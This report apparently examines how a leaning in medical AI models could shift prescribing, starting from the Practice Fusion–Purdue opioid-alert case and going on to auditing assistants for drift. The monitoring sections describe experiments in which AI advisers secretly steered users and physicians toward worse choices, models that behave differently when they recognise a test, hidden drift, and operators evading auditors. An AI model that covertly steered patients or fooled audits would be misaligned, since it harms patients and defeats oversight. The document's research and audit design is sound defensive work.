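Christina Nolan, then the US Attorney for Vermont, said that investigators in her office had discovered the case, Courthouse News reported. Prictor (2022) wrote in *Clinical Software and Bad Decisions* that it was unclear how the case came to light, and noted that whistle-blowers had started at least two of four major federal fraud cases against medical software companies. Nolan's office had settled with another records company, eClinicalWorks, in 2017, so its investigators knew the industry.

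Practice Fusion did not report the scheme, even after prosecutors had demanded documents about Purdue. It told prosecutors several times that it had found nothing troubling. In November 2018, prosecutors told the company they did not consider it cooperative, and they then carried out part of the investigation covertly. Practice Fusion removed its sponsored alerts only after prosecutors said in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges.

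No published court document attributes the scheme's discovery to routine monitoring of prescriptions or software. Federal certification of records software covered functions such as exporting patient data, and the government alleged that Practice Fusion had obtained its certification dishonestly. States had databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and most states now require doctors or pharmacists to check them, according to *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*. These databases can help identify a patient who collects opioids from several doctors or a doctor who prescribes extreme amounts, but a 6% rise spread across thousands of doctors would not fit either pattern.

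Li and Zhou found that the alerts had at least as large an effect in states with these programmes or with limits on opioid supply as in states without them. The lasting effect was smaller in states where the 2020 settlement attracted more public attention, which suggests that doctors adjusted once they knew about the bias. Before then, they had little chance of recognising it. Managed Healthcare Executive reported that officials from the US health department's inspector general's office compared a biased alert to advice from a trusted colleague who is secretly a sales representative.

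A few people had doubts at the time. A Purdue lawyer who attended a presentation of the results in December 2016 considered pausing the programme because it lacked a proper legal review. The documents Practice Fusion then supplied for the review left out the programme's commercial aim, and the alerts continued for more than two years.

At that presentation, Practice Fusion reported a general shift from immediate-release to extended-release opioids. The companies' public account of the programme, a conference poster, might have led readers to conclude that the alerts were reducing opioid use. It reported that the share of care plans that included opioid treatment had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%, but it did not examine prescriptions for extended-release opioids. The alerts had also led doctors to record thousands more care plans each month, so the share with opioids could have fallen even if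 the number of those plans had not.

### What happened to the two companies

Practice Fusion's $145 million covered more than the opioid scheme. It consisted of a criminal fine of $25.4 million, forfeiture of the $959,700 the company had received, and $118.6 million in civil settlements. The criminal charges concerned only the opioid alerts and came under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which bans payments for recommending products that federal health programmes pay for. The civil settlements also covered the certification claims and alleged kickbacks for thirteen other sponsored alert deals. Practice Fusion also had to hire an independent organisation to approve any sponsored alert before doctors saw it. Prosecutors later alleged that the company had violated the agreement, then resolved those allegations with it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States and Practice Fusion,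 Inc. Resolve Allegations of Violations*.

The sponsor appears in the 2020 settlement documents as "Pharma Co. X". Purdue pleaded guilty that November to three felonies, including one for conspiring with Practice Fusion. Purdue's chairman admitted in court that one purpose of the alerts was to increase sales of the company's extended-release opioids, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

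A judge sentenced Purdue on 28 April 2026 to a $3.544 billion fine and $2 billion in forfeiture, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Sentenced for Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*. The value that state, local and tribal governments receive through Purdue's bankruptcy could offset most of the forfeiture. Besides the paid alerts, the penalties covered much wider misconduct, including payments to doctors and misleading the Drug Enforcement Administration. The sentence cleared the way for a settlement of thousands of lawsuits, under which a company with a public-benefit mission would replace Purdue, according to Mulvihill (2026), *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve*.

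### Why a similar leaning in an assistant would be harder to prove

Practice Fusion's alerts followed fixed rules, so prosecutors could still read the conditions and the menu years later and compare them with the CDC's guideline. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so finding its leaning requires a large sample of answers from the same version, and the operator may have replaced that version by then.

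The alerts also reached doctors while they were deciding on treatment, whereas an assistant's suggestion usually reaches them only through the patient. But patients are less able than doctors to recognise an unsuitable drug.

Exposure to the alerts could also be traced, because Practice Fusion could count them and Li and Zhou could identify the doctors who had adopted its software. But prescription records do not normally show whether a patient consulted an AI assistant.

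The payment left a contract, budgets, sales forecasts and years of emails. Practice Fusion had to publish more than 400 documents about the scheme. The sales executive Steven Mack admitted deleting hundreds of relevant files to obstruct the investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Practice Fusion Sales Executive Pleads Guilty To Obstructing Government Investigations*. Enough evidence still survived to establish what both companies had intended. A secret payment to an assistant's operator would probably leave similar records. A leaning that came from training text would leave no record of payment and would not violate the Anti-Kickback Statute, so investigators would have to look for it in the assistant's answers and in what doctors prescribed.

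## A worked estimate of the shift in demand

Nobody has measured how much an assistant's leaning changes prescribing across a population, so any estimate has to combine measurements from other settings with assumptions. The basic formula is:

population change = reach × change among users

Reach is the share of patients who consult the assistant about a treatment decision, and the change among users is how much the leaning raises or lowers their chance of getting a prescription. If reach is 20% and prescribing among users rises by one percentage point, prescribing across all patients rises by 0.2 points, or 20,000 extra prescriptions in 10 million visits.

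Phreesia's *How AI chatbots are rapidly reshaping patients' health behaviors* says that the company's check-in software handled more than 180 million visits in 2025, or one in six visits in the United States. Ten million visits is therefore about 1% of the annual total, so the estimates below suit a leaning about a fairly common condition for which a drug is a realistic but not automatic option.

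### Reach among patients with an appointment

Phreesia also ran the survey that comes closest to measuring reach, because it questioned patients who had just checked in for an appointment. In April 2026, 21% of 3,322 patients said they used AI chatbots for health information, up from 18% about four months earlier. Similarly, 22% of American adults told Kikuchi and colleagues that they use chatbots to learn about treatments.

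Neither survey asked whether people had consulted a chatbot about the decision they were facing, and the share who had is probably lower than the surveys' figures. Respondents to Phreesia's voluntary digital survey may also be keener on technology than other patients. Phreesia sells marketing to drug companies, so it has some interest in showing that chatbots matter.

A reach of 20% is a reasonable middle figure, based loosely on measurement. For drugs taken mainly by older people, 10% may be closer. Only 17% of people aged 65 and over use chatbots for health, and if these users are as likely as others to ask about treatments, about 11% of the age group would do so. For drugs taken mainly by people under 50, reach could be as high as 40%, roughly the share of that age group who use chatbots for health at all.

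### How many users act on the advice

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had about 2,300 people in the United Kingdom talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. For health problems, the figure was 73.0%. People were about as likely to follow advice with serious consequences as advice with trivial ones.

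These figures overstate the assistant's influence on medical decisions. In the control group, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Many people may therefore say this whatever they discussed. The participants were not patients facing a decision about a drug, and nobody checked what they did afterward.

Surveys cover medicines more directly. Rock Health's *The tortoise and the hare of care* reports a December 2025 survey of 8,000 American adults, and SingleCare, which sells drug discounts, surveyed 1,000 in March 2026. *Generative AI use before medical visits* recruited people in Poland through social media. *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults* surveyed 2,460 people, of whom about a third were students and 29% were technology workers.

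| Survey | Who answered | What they said they did after consulting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rock Health | People who had used chatbots for health | 40% consulted a provider, 18% adjusted a medicine |
| SingleCare | People who had used AI to guide how they took medicines | 23% started a medicine, 16% stopped one, 20% changed a dose |
| *Generative AI use before medical visits* | 880 people who used AI for health | Without seeing a doctor first, 21% used an over-the-counter medicine and 6% stopped a medicine |
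| *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust* | 1,525 people who had used AI for health advice | 30% changed a decision about care, 19% put off or cancelled care |

The percentages in the last two rows are shares of everyone who had consulted AI, which makes them easier to compare with the others. SingleCare's figures are the least reliable. Its headline claim is that 49% changed how they took a medicine because of AI, but in its breakdown by age, only the youngest group exceeds 49% and most groups are well below it.

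The surveys show that people often act after consulting an assistant, including by starting or stopping drugs, but not how many would have done the same without it. They are even less informative about the effect of a leaning, which is the difference between what people do after one version of an answer and after another. There are three ways to estimate that difference: scaling down the result of the Sichuan trial, comparing a leaning with advertising, and counting the extra requests that patients make to doctors.

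### Scaling down the Sichuan trial

Chen and colleagues estimated that using a mostly cautious chatbot before a visit lowered the chance of a prescription by 27 percentage points. Suppose an update replaced caution with a recommendation without caveats in 5% of the chatbot's answers. If the effect on prescribing were proportional, the update would raise prescribing among users by 5% of 27 points, or 1.35 points. If 20% of patients used the chatbot, prescribing would rise by 0.27 points across all patients, or 27,000 extra prescriptions in 10 million visits.

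The 27 points was measured, the 20% was loosely measured, and the 5% is assumed. An auditor could detect a change to 5% of replies. The chatbot mentioned ordinary medicines in 59% of its replies, so such a change would raise the share of those mentions with a clean recommendation from 19% to about 28%.

Proportionality is a strong assumption, mainly because part of the 27 points may have come from patients being better prepared for the visit. An update that changed only the wording about medicines would not affect their preparation. If better preparation accounted for half of the effect, the estimate would fall to 13,500.

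The assumption could also make the estimate too low. Cautions about ordinary medicines appeared in about 41% of replies. If they had caused the entire fall in prescribing, changing 5% of all replies would remove about an eighth of the cautions and raise prescribing among users by 3.3 percentage points, not 1.35. But that would mean every 100 cautious replies had prevented about 65 prescriptions, which is hard to believe, so the calculation gives more reason to doubt that the cautions caused the entire fall than to raise the estimate.

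Finally, prescribing at the hospital had more room to fall than to rise, so removing a caution may have a different effect from adding one. For these reasons, 27 extra prescriptions per 100 changed answers is best treated as a high estimate.

### A comparison with advertising

If the elasticity of sales to advertising is constant, then:

new sales ÷ old sales = (new advertising ÷ old advertising)^elasticity

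Sinkinson and Starc estimated that a cholesterol drug's sales have an elasticity of 0.0761 with respect to its own advertising. Doubling the advertising therefore multiplies sales by 2^0.0761, an increase of about 5.4%. If all the advertised brands doubled their advertising, sales of unadvertised drugs in the class would rise by about 1.3%, based on an elasticity of 0.0188.

We can't convert these figures into an estimate for an assistant, because nobody has measured how the effect of one answer on demand compares with that of one advertisement. An answer could easily have as much effect as dozens of advertisements, or less than one if it doesn't mention the drug until the fourth paragraph.

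A comparison with advertising can still show whether an estimate from another source is large or small. The 0.27 points from the Sichuan calculation would be a relative rise of about 0.3% in that hospital's 87% prescribing rate. The advertising studies support an elasticity of 0.02 to 0.2 for a whole class, so companies would have to increase their advertising for the class by 2% to 17% to get the same rise. The rise is also about 15% as large as the fall in patient numbers in Sinkinson and Starc's simulated advertising ban, which is a lot for a change in one answer out of 20.

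### Counting extra requests

The third approach multiplies the extra share of patients who ask for a drug by the effect of a request on prescribing. Each step can be estimated, although most of the numbers come from settings unlike this one.

| Step | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers that alter what the patient wants | 18% | Borrowed from an experiment in which an assistant promoted one of two novels |
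| Patients who then discuss it with a doctor | 52% | Borrowed from Phreesia, where 48% of users did not discuss the chatbot's information |
| Rise in prescribing caused by a request | 30 points | Measured with actors asking for antidepressants (22 to 45 points) |
| Extra prescriptions per 100 changed answers | About 3 | Calculated |

If 5% of answers change and reach is 20%, this comes to 0.03 percentage points across all patients, or 3,000 extra prescriptions in 10 million visits. That is a ninth of the estimate based on the Sichuan trial. Both calculations use the same reach and share of changed answers, so they differ only in how many prescriptions follow from each changed answer.

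The trial's figure covers everything that changed at the visit, including patients who turned down a drug the doctor offered and doctors who changed their minds after hearing a clearer history. The figure of 3 is based only on requests, so it could be too low.

The estimate could also be too high, because the 18% is the least reliable number in the table and rests on a guess about what a neutral assistant's users would have chosen. Changing a sentence about side effects would presumably persuade fewer people than a sales pitch for a book. Patients are also wary of chatbots' advice on treatment. Only 10% of those Phreesia surveyed trusted chatbots to help manage an ongoing condition, compared with 54% for understanding symptoms.

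### Switching between brands

A leaning toward one brand needs a different formula, because most of its effect is to move patients who would have taken something else. If s is the brand's current share of prescriptions, its odds are s ÷ (1 − s), and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. When a leaning adds a small amount b to the log-odds:

change in share ≈ b × s × (1 − s)

If b is 0.1, a brand with a 30% share gains 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points. The gain is largest, at 2.5 points, for a brand with half the market. A brand with 5% would gain only about half a point, since few patients are close to choosing it.

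The 2.1-point gain in share applies only to the assistant's users. If they account for 20% of prescriptions in the class, the brand gains 0.42 points overall, or 42,000 of every 10 million prescriptions, without anyone new starting treatment. This would increase the brand's sales by 1.4%. Sinkinson and Starc's advertising elasticities imply that its maker could get the same increase by advertising 10% to 20% more.

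The value of b is an assumption. In the Harvard and Mount Sinai experiment, a labelled advertisement raised the promoted drug's share of the models' answers from 35% to 47.6%, which corresponds to a b of about 0.5. If every user ended up with the drug the model chose, an effect that large would raise a brand's share among users from 30% to 42% and its overall share by about 2.4 points. Generic substitution alone makes such a large shift unlikely for most drugs. A b of 0.1 assumes that about a fifth of the effect remains after the patient's own views, the doctor and the insurer have influenced the choice.

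### Low, middle and high cases

For total prescribing, the Sichuan trial and the count of requests fit into one expanded formula:

population change = reach × share of answers changed × extra prescriptions per changed answer

| Input | Basis | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | Loosely measured | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Share of answers changed | Assumed | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Extra prescriptions per 100 changed answers | Calculated from borrowed measurements | 3 | 9 | 27 |
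| Change across all patients, in points | Calculated | 0.006 | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Extra prescriptions in 10 million visits | Calculated | 600 | 9,000 | 108,000 |

The middle value of 9 is the geometric mean of 3 and 27. It is a compromise between two doubtful figures, and no experiment has produced it. The 10% in the high case is less extreme than it may look, because the drug advertisement changed nearly 13% of the models' answers.

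The high case is 180 times the low one, but all three inputs would have to be at their extremes to produce either. If the errors in the inputs are independent, their ranges can be combined like standard errors, by adding squares on a logarithmic scale, which gives a range of about 2,000 to 37,000. This range is a more useful summary than the table's outer columns, but its accuracy depends on that of the input ranges.

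To see which input matters most, one can vary each in turn and keep the other two at their middle values.

| Input varied | From | To | Extra prescriptions in 10 million visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 10% | 40% | 4,500 to 18,000 |
| Share of answers changed | 2% | 10% | 3,600 to 18,000 |
| Extra prescriptions per 100 changed answers | 3 | 27 | 3,000 to 27,000 |

The number of prescriptions per changed answer matters most because it is the least certain. Measuring it reliably would require an experiment that gives different patients different versions of an assistant and then tracks their prescriptions. Better surveys would narrow the range for reach, and repeated audits could measure the share of answers that an update changes.

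The estimates apply equally to a loss of prescriptions when an assistant becomes more cautious. They count prescriptions whether or not patients need them.

### Reasons the shift could be smaller

Doctors are the most obvious filter. In a survey commissioned by the booking company Zocdoc, 83% of healthcare providers reported having to correct misinformation from AI. Wolters Kluwer's *Patients are using AI to drive more engaged conversations with their doctors* reports that 59% of patients said the clinician welcomed and engaged with AI-generated information, while 39% described a cooler response. Less receptive doctors also seem to be influenced, since in Sichuan the effect among doctors who were less enthusiastic about patients' outside knowledge was about three-quarters of the average.

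The middle figure needs no further large discount for doctors' decisions, because both of its sources already reflect them. The Sichuan trial measured what doctors prescribed, and the 30 points in the count of requests are what remained after doctors refused some.

Insurers would mainly reduce the shift between brands. If they switched half of the extra brand requests to a generic, the 42,000 prescriptions would fall to 21,000, but the same number of people would be on treatment.

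The shift would be smaller if only one assistant had the leaning. Of the patients in Phreesia's survey who used chatbots for health, 75% used ChatGPT, 44% Gemini and 12% Claude. A leaning confined to ChatGPT would reach at most three-quarters of them, which lowers the middle case from 9,000 to about 6,800. One confined to Claude would produce about 1,100 at most. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many patients use several assistants, and some of these patients would get a different answer from another assistant.

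Patients also check AI answers against other sources. According to Merck Manuals' *Survey Shows More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools* (2026), 90% of people who use AI for medical information take steps to check it. The most common steps were talking to a healthcare professional (41%) and comparing the answer with other AI tools or online sources (39%). SingleCare found less checking, with 32% taking no steps.

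Checking an answer may not undo the effect of a leaning. Someone who looks up whether a statin can cause muscle pain will find that it can, and may then be more convinced by an answer that dwelt on that risk. If comparing sources cancelled the effect for half of the 39% who do it, the middle case would fall by about a fifth. If the leaning were also confined to ChatGPT, about 5,400 extra prescriptions would remain.

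### Reasons it could be larger

The estimates assume that each patient receives one answer, but many ask repeatedly. In Phreesia's survey, 42% of users asked chatbots about health at least weekly, and in Rock Health's, 64% did. If each conversation has a 5% chance of including a changed answer, the chance of seeing at least one changed answer over four conversations is 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. The middle case would then rise from 9,000 to about 33,000.

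That calculation assumes the chances are independent and that one changed answer has the same effect regardless of the other three. Three cautious answers would probably weaken the effect of an enthusiastic one. Still, a patient who consults an assistant through months of treatment has many more chances to be influenced than the patients in Sichuan, most of whom exchanged a single message with the chatbot.

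Online prescribing could make a patient's request for a drug more likely to succeed. In SingleCare's survey, 14% had used AI to find telehealth services that prescribe certain medicines, and 12% had used it to work out what to say to get a prescription. Suppose a patient's preference for a drug were twice as likely to lead to a prescription through telehealth as through an ordinary visit. If a tenth of prescribing decisions were made through telehealth, the total shift in demand would rise by only a tenth. For a drug sold mainly online, such as a hair-loss treatment, the shift could nearly double.

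The middle case already assumes that every assistant has the same leaning, so the dominance of one assistant would not push the total above it. Dominance would make that assumption more likely to hold, because a single company's update could affect most users at once. Phreesia's data show a trend toward more competition. ChatGPT's share of users fell from 80% to 75% in about four months, while Claude's tripled from 4%.

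The estimate may need its largest upward correction for leanings against drugs that people already take, because patients can stop a drug without talking to a doctor or getting the doctor's agreement. Without those two steps, the count of requests would give 18 patients stopping per 100 changed answers, about six times the number who would start. *Patients are checking physicians against AI, causing frustration* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that patients of Jason Goldman, an internist in Florida, have used chatbot conversations to justify stopping cholesterol drugs.

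Eighteen is almost certainly too many, because giving up a drug that seems to be working is a bigger step than picking a different novel. Advertising had almost no effect on whether people stayed on Lipitor, for instance. But a few extra patients stopping each month would add up, and their doctors might not find out until the next appointment.

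## Monitoring the assistant's answers for drift

An outside group can look for drift by asking each version of an assistant the same patient questions and comparing how often the answers recommend each treatment. With enough questions, it can detect changes far too small for any user to notice, but only the developer can make some of the most useful measurements.

### Why complaints are a poor warning

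People who receive slanted advice seldom notice. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 233 participants, some of whom consulted an AI adviser that secretly promoted a worse option in everyday decisions, such as choosing a weight-loss medicine. In the financial scenarios, preferences for inferior options rose by up to 38 percentage points, yet 79% to 87% of participants called the slanted advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one.

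Doctors did little better in an experiment by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*. They gave 225 physicians an AI that sometimes steered them towards harmful decisions in their own field. The physicians made the harmful choice at 49% of the targeted points, compared with 2% when the same model was used to help them. Only two reported suspecting the steering. Physicians would presumably be even less likely to suspect a mild leaning between two reasonable drugs.

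### How many answers a comparison needs

To test for drift, auditors write questions as patients would ask them and send each one many times to the old and new versions of the assistant, keeping the wording and settings the same. Another model then records which treatments each answer recommends.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Of the 41 models in the mental health audit, Flathers and colleagues could pin only five to a dated version. They accessed the rest through names or identifiers, and developers can update the models behind some of these without notice. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, describes a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

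If the old version recommends a drug in a share p₁ of answers and the new one in a share p₂, the number of independent answers needed from each is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change.

| Change in how often the drug is recommended | Answers needed from each version |
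|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 39,200 |
| 50% to 52% | 9,800 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% to 60% | 385 |
| 5% to 7% | 2,210 |

Detecting a change half as large takes about four times as many answers. A two-point change is easier to detect for a drug that the assistant seldom recommends, because the answers vary less. An auditor could detect a change in 5% of answers, the middle case assumed in the worked estimate, with about 1,560 answers.

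The 41-model audit is too small to monitor drift. It has 18 answers per model on the drugs for any one condition, so if a model recommended a drug half the time, the audit could reliably detect only a change of about 40 percentage points or more in that rate. Its strength is its breadth, and auditors could reuse its questions with many more repetitions.

The sample sizes above also treat every answer as independent, but repeated answers to the same question are not. Suppose an update raises the recommendation rate by two percentage points on average, but the rise varies between questions with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. With fewer than about 200 questions, auditors would have less than an 80% chance of detecting the average rise, however many times they repeated each question, because the result would depend too much on which questions they happened to choose.

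| Questions | Answers to each question, per version | Total answers per version |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 182 | 45,600 |
| 400 | 48 | 19,200 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 12,200 |
| 2,000 | 5 or 6 | 10,900 |

New questions therefore add more information than repeated or reworded ones. In Kaplan's data, answers to paraphrases of the same question were similar enough to multiply the variance of a comparison by up to three. Tripling the variance would raise the number of answers needed from 9,800 to 29,400.

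### False alarms across hundreds of drugs

An auditor who tests 500 drugs at the 5% level after each update should expect about 25 false alarms per update, even if the updates changed nothing. If the developer releases ten updates a year, the auditor should expect about 250 false alarms a year.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The threshold for each drug is then 0.01%, and the sample needed to detect a rise from 50% to 52% grows from 9,800 to about 28,000 answers. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, which is stricter than an auditor needs if an alarm only leads to a closer look.

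The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the share of alarms that are false. For each drug, the auditor calculates a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least that large if nothing had changed. The auditor sorts the 500 p-values from smallest to largest, compares the one in position i with 0.05 × i ÷ 500, and flags every drug up to and including the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. If the last one is the twentieth, with a p-value below 0.002, the auditor flags 20 drugs and should expect no more than about one false alarm.

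Auditors can also ask the questions again. If they collect fresh answers for the 25 false alarms, fewer than one on average will show another significant change in the same direction. But with 9,800 answers in each round, a real two-point change would be detected in both rounds only 64% of the time, so the second round should be larger.

A single answer about depression shows whether the assistant recommended each antidepressant, so the number of answers needed grows with the number of conditions, not the number of drugs. Covering 50 conditions with 9,800 answers each would take 490,000 answers per version. At an assumed cost of one cent per answer, that is about $5,000, which a university or a regulator could easily afford.

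### An instrument tested on known drift

Kaplan's October 2026 paper is the most careful attempt yet to find how small a change such a test can detect. It measures what Kaplan calls a model's disposition, meaning stable tendencies such as refusing dangerous requests, rather than preferences between treatments. The method would also work for treatment preferences if the questions were changed.

The main test used 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would take more resources than its task needed, and 30 about whether it would accept human oversight. Each question had six paraphrases. Another 35 questions asked for help with something harmful. A separate model classified the answers.

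Kaplan first measured the noise by having each model answer every question twice. The two sets of answers did not truly differ, so any difference the test found was an error. On self-interest, it found one in 2 of 40 cases, about as often as chance would predict. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers. The classifier contributed only 2% to 16%, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

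The smallest change the test could reliably detect was 3 to 11 percentage points on the two main sets of questions and 11 to 23 points on harmful requests. It therefore could not reliably detect a two-point leaning. Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, so a test that can detect an eight-point change with 30 questions would need about 480 questions to detect a two-point change.

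Kaplan created drift of known strength by training two small open models further on 6,000 medical answers and varying the share that were subtly harmful. One of them, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B, can reason step by step before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with reasoning on and off. The table shows how much more or less often Qwen gave the acceptable answer about self-interest than it did after training on correct advice alone. It also shows how often Qwen gave harmful answers to new medical questions.

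| Harmful share of training answers | Self-interest, reasoning on | Self-interest, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 0% | 8% |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points | 0% | 25% |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points | 2% | 42% |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points | 7% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the test missed almost all of the change until at least 90% of the training answers were harmful. Kaplan concludes that the drift was already present and that reasoning kept it out of the answers. Patients are affected by the answers they receive, so a model that always reasoned first would have been mostly harmless when 75% of the training answers were harmful. But operators often shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. Auditors should test the model with reasoning on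 and off, since users may get different advice when it is off.

An overall score can also miss drift. In a preliminary run across seven dispositions, the combined score did not change detectably, but the self-interest score fell by about 18 points. Similarly, an assistant could recommend the same number of drugs as before while moving patients from one drug to another.

Training the other model, Llama 3.1, on medical advice lowered its refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points, even though the advice was correct. A developer who improves an assistant's medical knowledge could therefore unintentionally change its other behaviour.

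Comparisons over time are also difficult because readings of the same unmodified model differed by up to about three points between servers, more than the two-point leaning in the example. Auditors should therefore test the old and new versions at the same time, which is possible only while the developer keeps both available.

Even if a classifier treats both versions alike, its errors make real changes look smaller, so they don't cancel out completely, contrary to Kaplan's argument. The classifier of medical answers recognised only 77% of known harmful ones, so a two-point rise would look like a rise of about 1.5. A classifier could also report a change in an assistant's recommendations when an update had changed only its phrasing. In the Sichuan study, for example, the classifier counted "the doctor may prescribe" as a clean recommendation. Comparing two samples from the same version would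 not reveal this error. Keeping every answer would at least let auditors rescore both versions with a better classifier.

In the study, Kaplan deliberately induced drift in two small models. The study did not test any commercial provider's updates, so it doesn't show how often or how far the leading assistants drift.

### A shift with the same weights and prompt

Flathers and colleagues cite a November 2026 study by Roy Perlis of Massachusetts General Hospital, *Silent manipulation of mental health treatment recommendations from a large language model*. They say it shows that a model's depression treatment recommendations can shift silently without any change to its prompt or its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

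The word "manipulation" in the title suggests that Perlis caused the shift deliberately, so the study is evidence that such a shift is possible, but not that any developer has caused one. Flathers and colleagues do not explain the method. One known way to change a model's behaviour without editing its weights or prompt is to alter its activations, the intermediate values it computes while producing an answer.

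A regulator could miss such a change if it confirmed only that an operator was running the approved model with the approved instructions. Repeating questions over time could still reveal it, as long as they went through the same system as patients' questions.

### What an outside test can miss

Auditors usually send their questions through a programming interface, without the instructions, web search and memory that consumer assistants add. A leaning could enter through any of these, for instance if the assistant's searches began to return a drug company's pages more often.

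*Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, published by JAMA Network, compared how three versions of ChatGPT responded to messages with signs of psychosis. GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people use. The confidence intervals overlapped, so the gap is uncertain, but auditors who tested only the best model could still have formed too favourable a view of what the public receives. Auditors should also test through ordinary free and paid accounts, some new and some with a realistic history, although this is slower and the operator's terms may forbid automating it.

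Tests that ask single questions miss what happens later in a conversation. *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them* (Luthra, 2026) found that models correctly criticised false claims in isolation but affirmed the same claims in conversation. When prompted to push back, the models returned to agreeing within a few turns. Most of the tests used one small model and concerned delusions, but an assistant might similarly give in to a patient who keeps asking for a drug. Auditors can test this with simulated patients. *AI, medical publishing, trust, and safety* (Perlis, 2026) describes STELLA, a system that creates patients with different personalities and has them talk to chatbots over several turns.

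An assistant's answers can also vary with the language of the question. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o rated its likelihood of recommending a therapist at 81 when it read a message in English and 72 when it read the same message in Chinese. An audit conducted only in English could therefore miss a change that affected only Chinese speakers.

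Models may also recognise a test and answer differently. Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like a test. The self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, which is mildly reassuring about using tests to detect unintended drift. A leaning that came from training text has no obvious reason to disappear during an audit.

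An operator trying to hide a slant could identify the auditors' accounts and send them unslanted answers, much as Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run more cleanly during emissions tests. Auditors can make this harder by using many ordinary accounts, basing questions on real patients' messages and keeping the questions secret.

### Change is easier to show than bias

If an audit finds that an assistant now recommends antidepressants in 52% of answers about mild depression, up from 50%, auditors still need a baseline to judge which rate is better. Doctors' recommendations could serve as that baseline, but they can differ by specialty. In Levkovich (2025), *Evaluating Diagnostic Accuracy and Treatment Efficacy in Mental Health*, general practitioners and psychiatrists read the same description of early schizophrenia, and 65% of the general practitioners recommended a social worker,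 compared with 32% of the psychiatrists. An assistant that did so half the time would lean towards social workers compared with the psychiatrists, but away from them compared with the general practitioners.

Agreement among professionals does not settle the choice of baseline either. They recommended antidepressants for the same patient at rates of at least 85%, while Claude did so in 30% of answers and Gemini in 50%. Antipsychotics are the standard treatment for schizophrenia, so the models whose answers differed from the professionals' may have been closer to the guidelines. The study used models that are now well out of date, but choosing a baseline is still a problem.

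Auditors could also compare the assistant's answers with what doctors prescribe. Wanjek reports that five models' choices among products with the same active ingredient often differed from doctors' prescriptions. In that narrow case, price is a better baseline than prescribing, because the products should work alike and the cheapest is usually the sensible choice.

Official guidelines can also provide a baseline where they give a clear answer. Johnson and Gaissmaier tested models in two waves and found that the newer models' answers matched the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force much more often. Most of the mismatched answers were indefinite rather than contrary to the recommendations. Drift toward the guidelines is probably an improvement. But guidelines tend to leave the choice open in borderline cases, where leanings matter most.

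### What only the developer can measure

The developer can see what patients ask, which no outside question set can fully reproduce. It could run a classifier over a random sample of health conversations, record the condition and the treatments recommended, and publish only the totals for each version of the assistant. No employee would need to read the conversations. In 2024, Anthropic described a similar system called Clio, which summarises and groups users' conversations.

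Leaving out small groups and adding random noise to the counts would protect privacy further. If an assistant recommended a statin in 5,000 of 10,000 conversations, noise that changed the count by ten would alter the rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Health information has special protection under European data law, so a developer would still need a legal basis for the analysis.

Logs can be misleading if the users or their questions change. A frightening news story about statins might bring in thousands of worried patients, and the assistant might then recommend statins less often even though its answer to any given question had not changed.

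A holdout group solves this problem. When the developer releases an update, it keeps a random 1% of users on the old version and compares the answers they receive with everyone else's over the same weeks. The news story would affect both groups equally, so any difference beyond chance would come from the update.

The large assistants have more than enough users for this. With 300 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health, a 1% holdout group would include 3 million people. If one in 1,000 asked about statins, that would be 3,000 people a week. Detecting a change from 50% to 52% would take about 4,900 people in the holdout group. This is fewer than the 9,800 above because the other group is so large that it adds almost no noise. The developer could detect the change within two weeks.

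A holdout group measures only the effect of the update. If the old version already favoured a drug, both groups would receive that leaning, so the comparison would miss it. Running two versions also costs money. The developer would have to end the comparison early if a version had a known safety fault, because keeping people on it would be wrong. If some users agreed to link their pharmacy records, the same comparison could measure the effect on prescriptions, which is the largest gap in the worked estimate.

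Publishing version dates would take much less work. Outside researchers need to know when an update reached users and what share of them had it each day, since companies often release updates gradually. The record should include changes to the product's instructions and search, because these can alter recommendations even when the model stays the same.

### What regulators can demand

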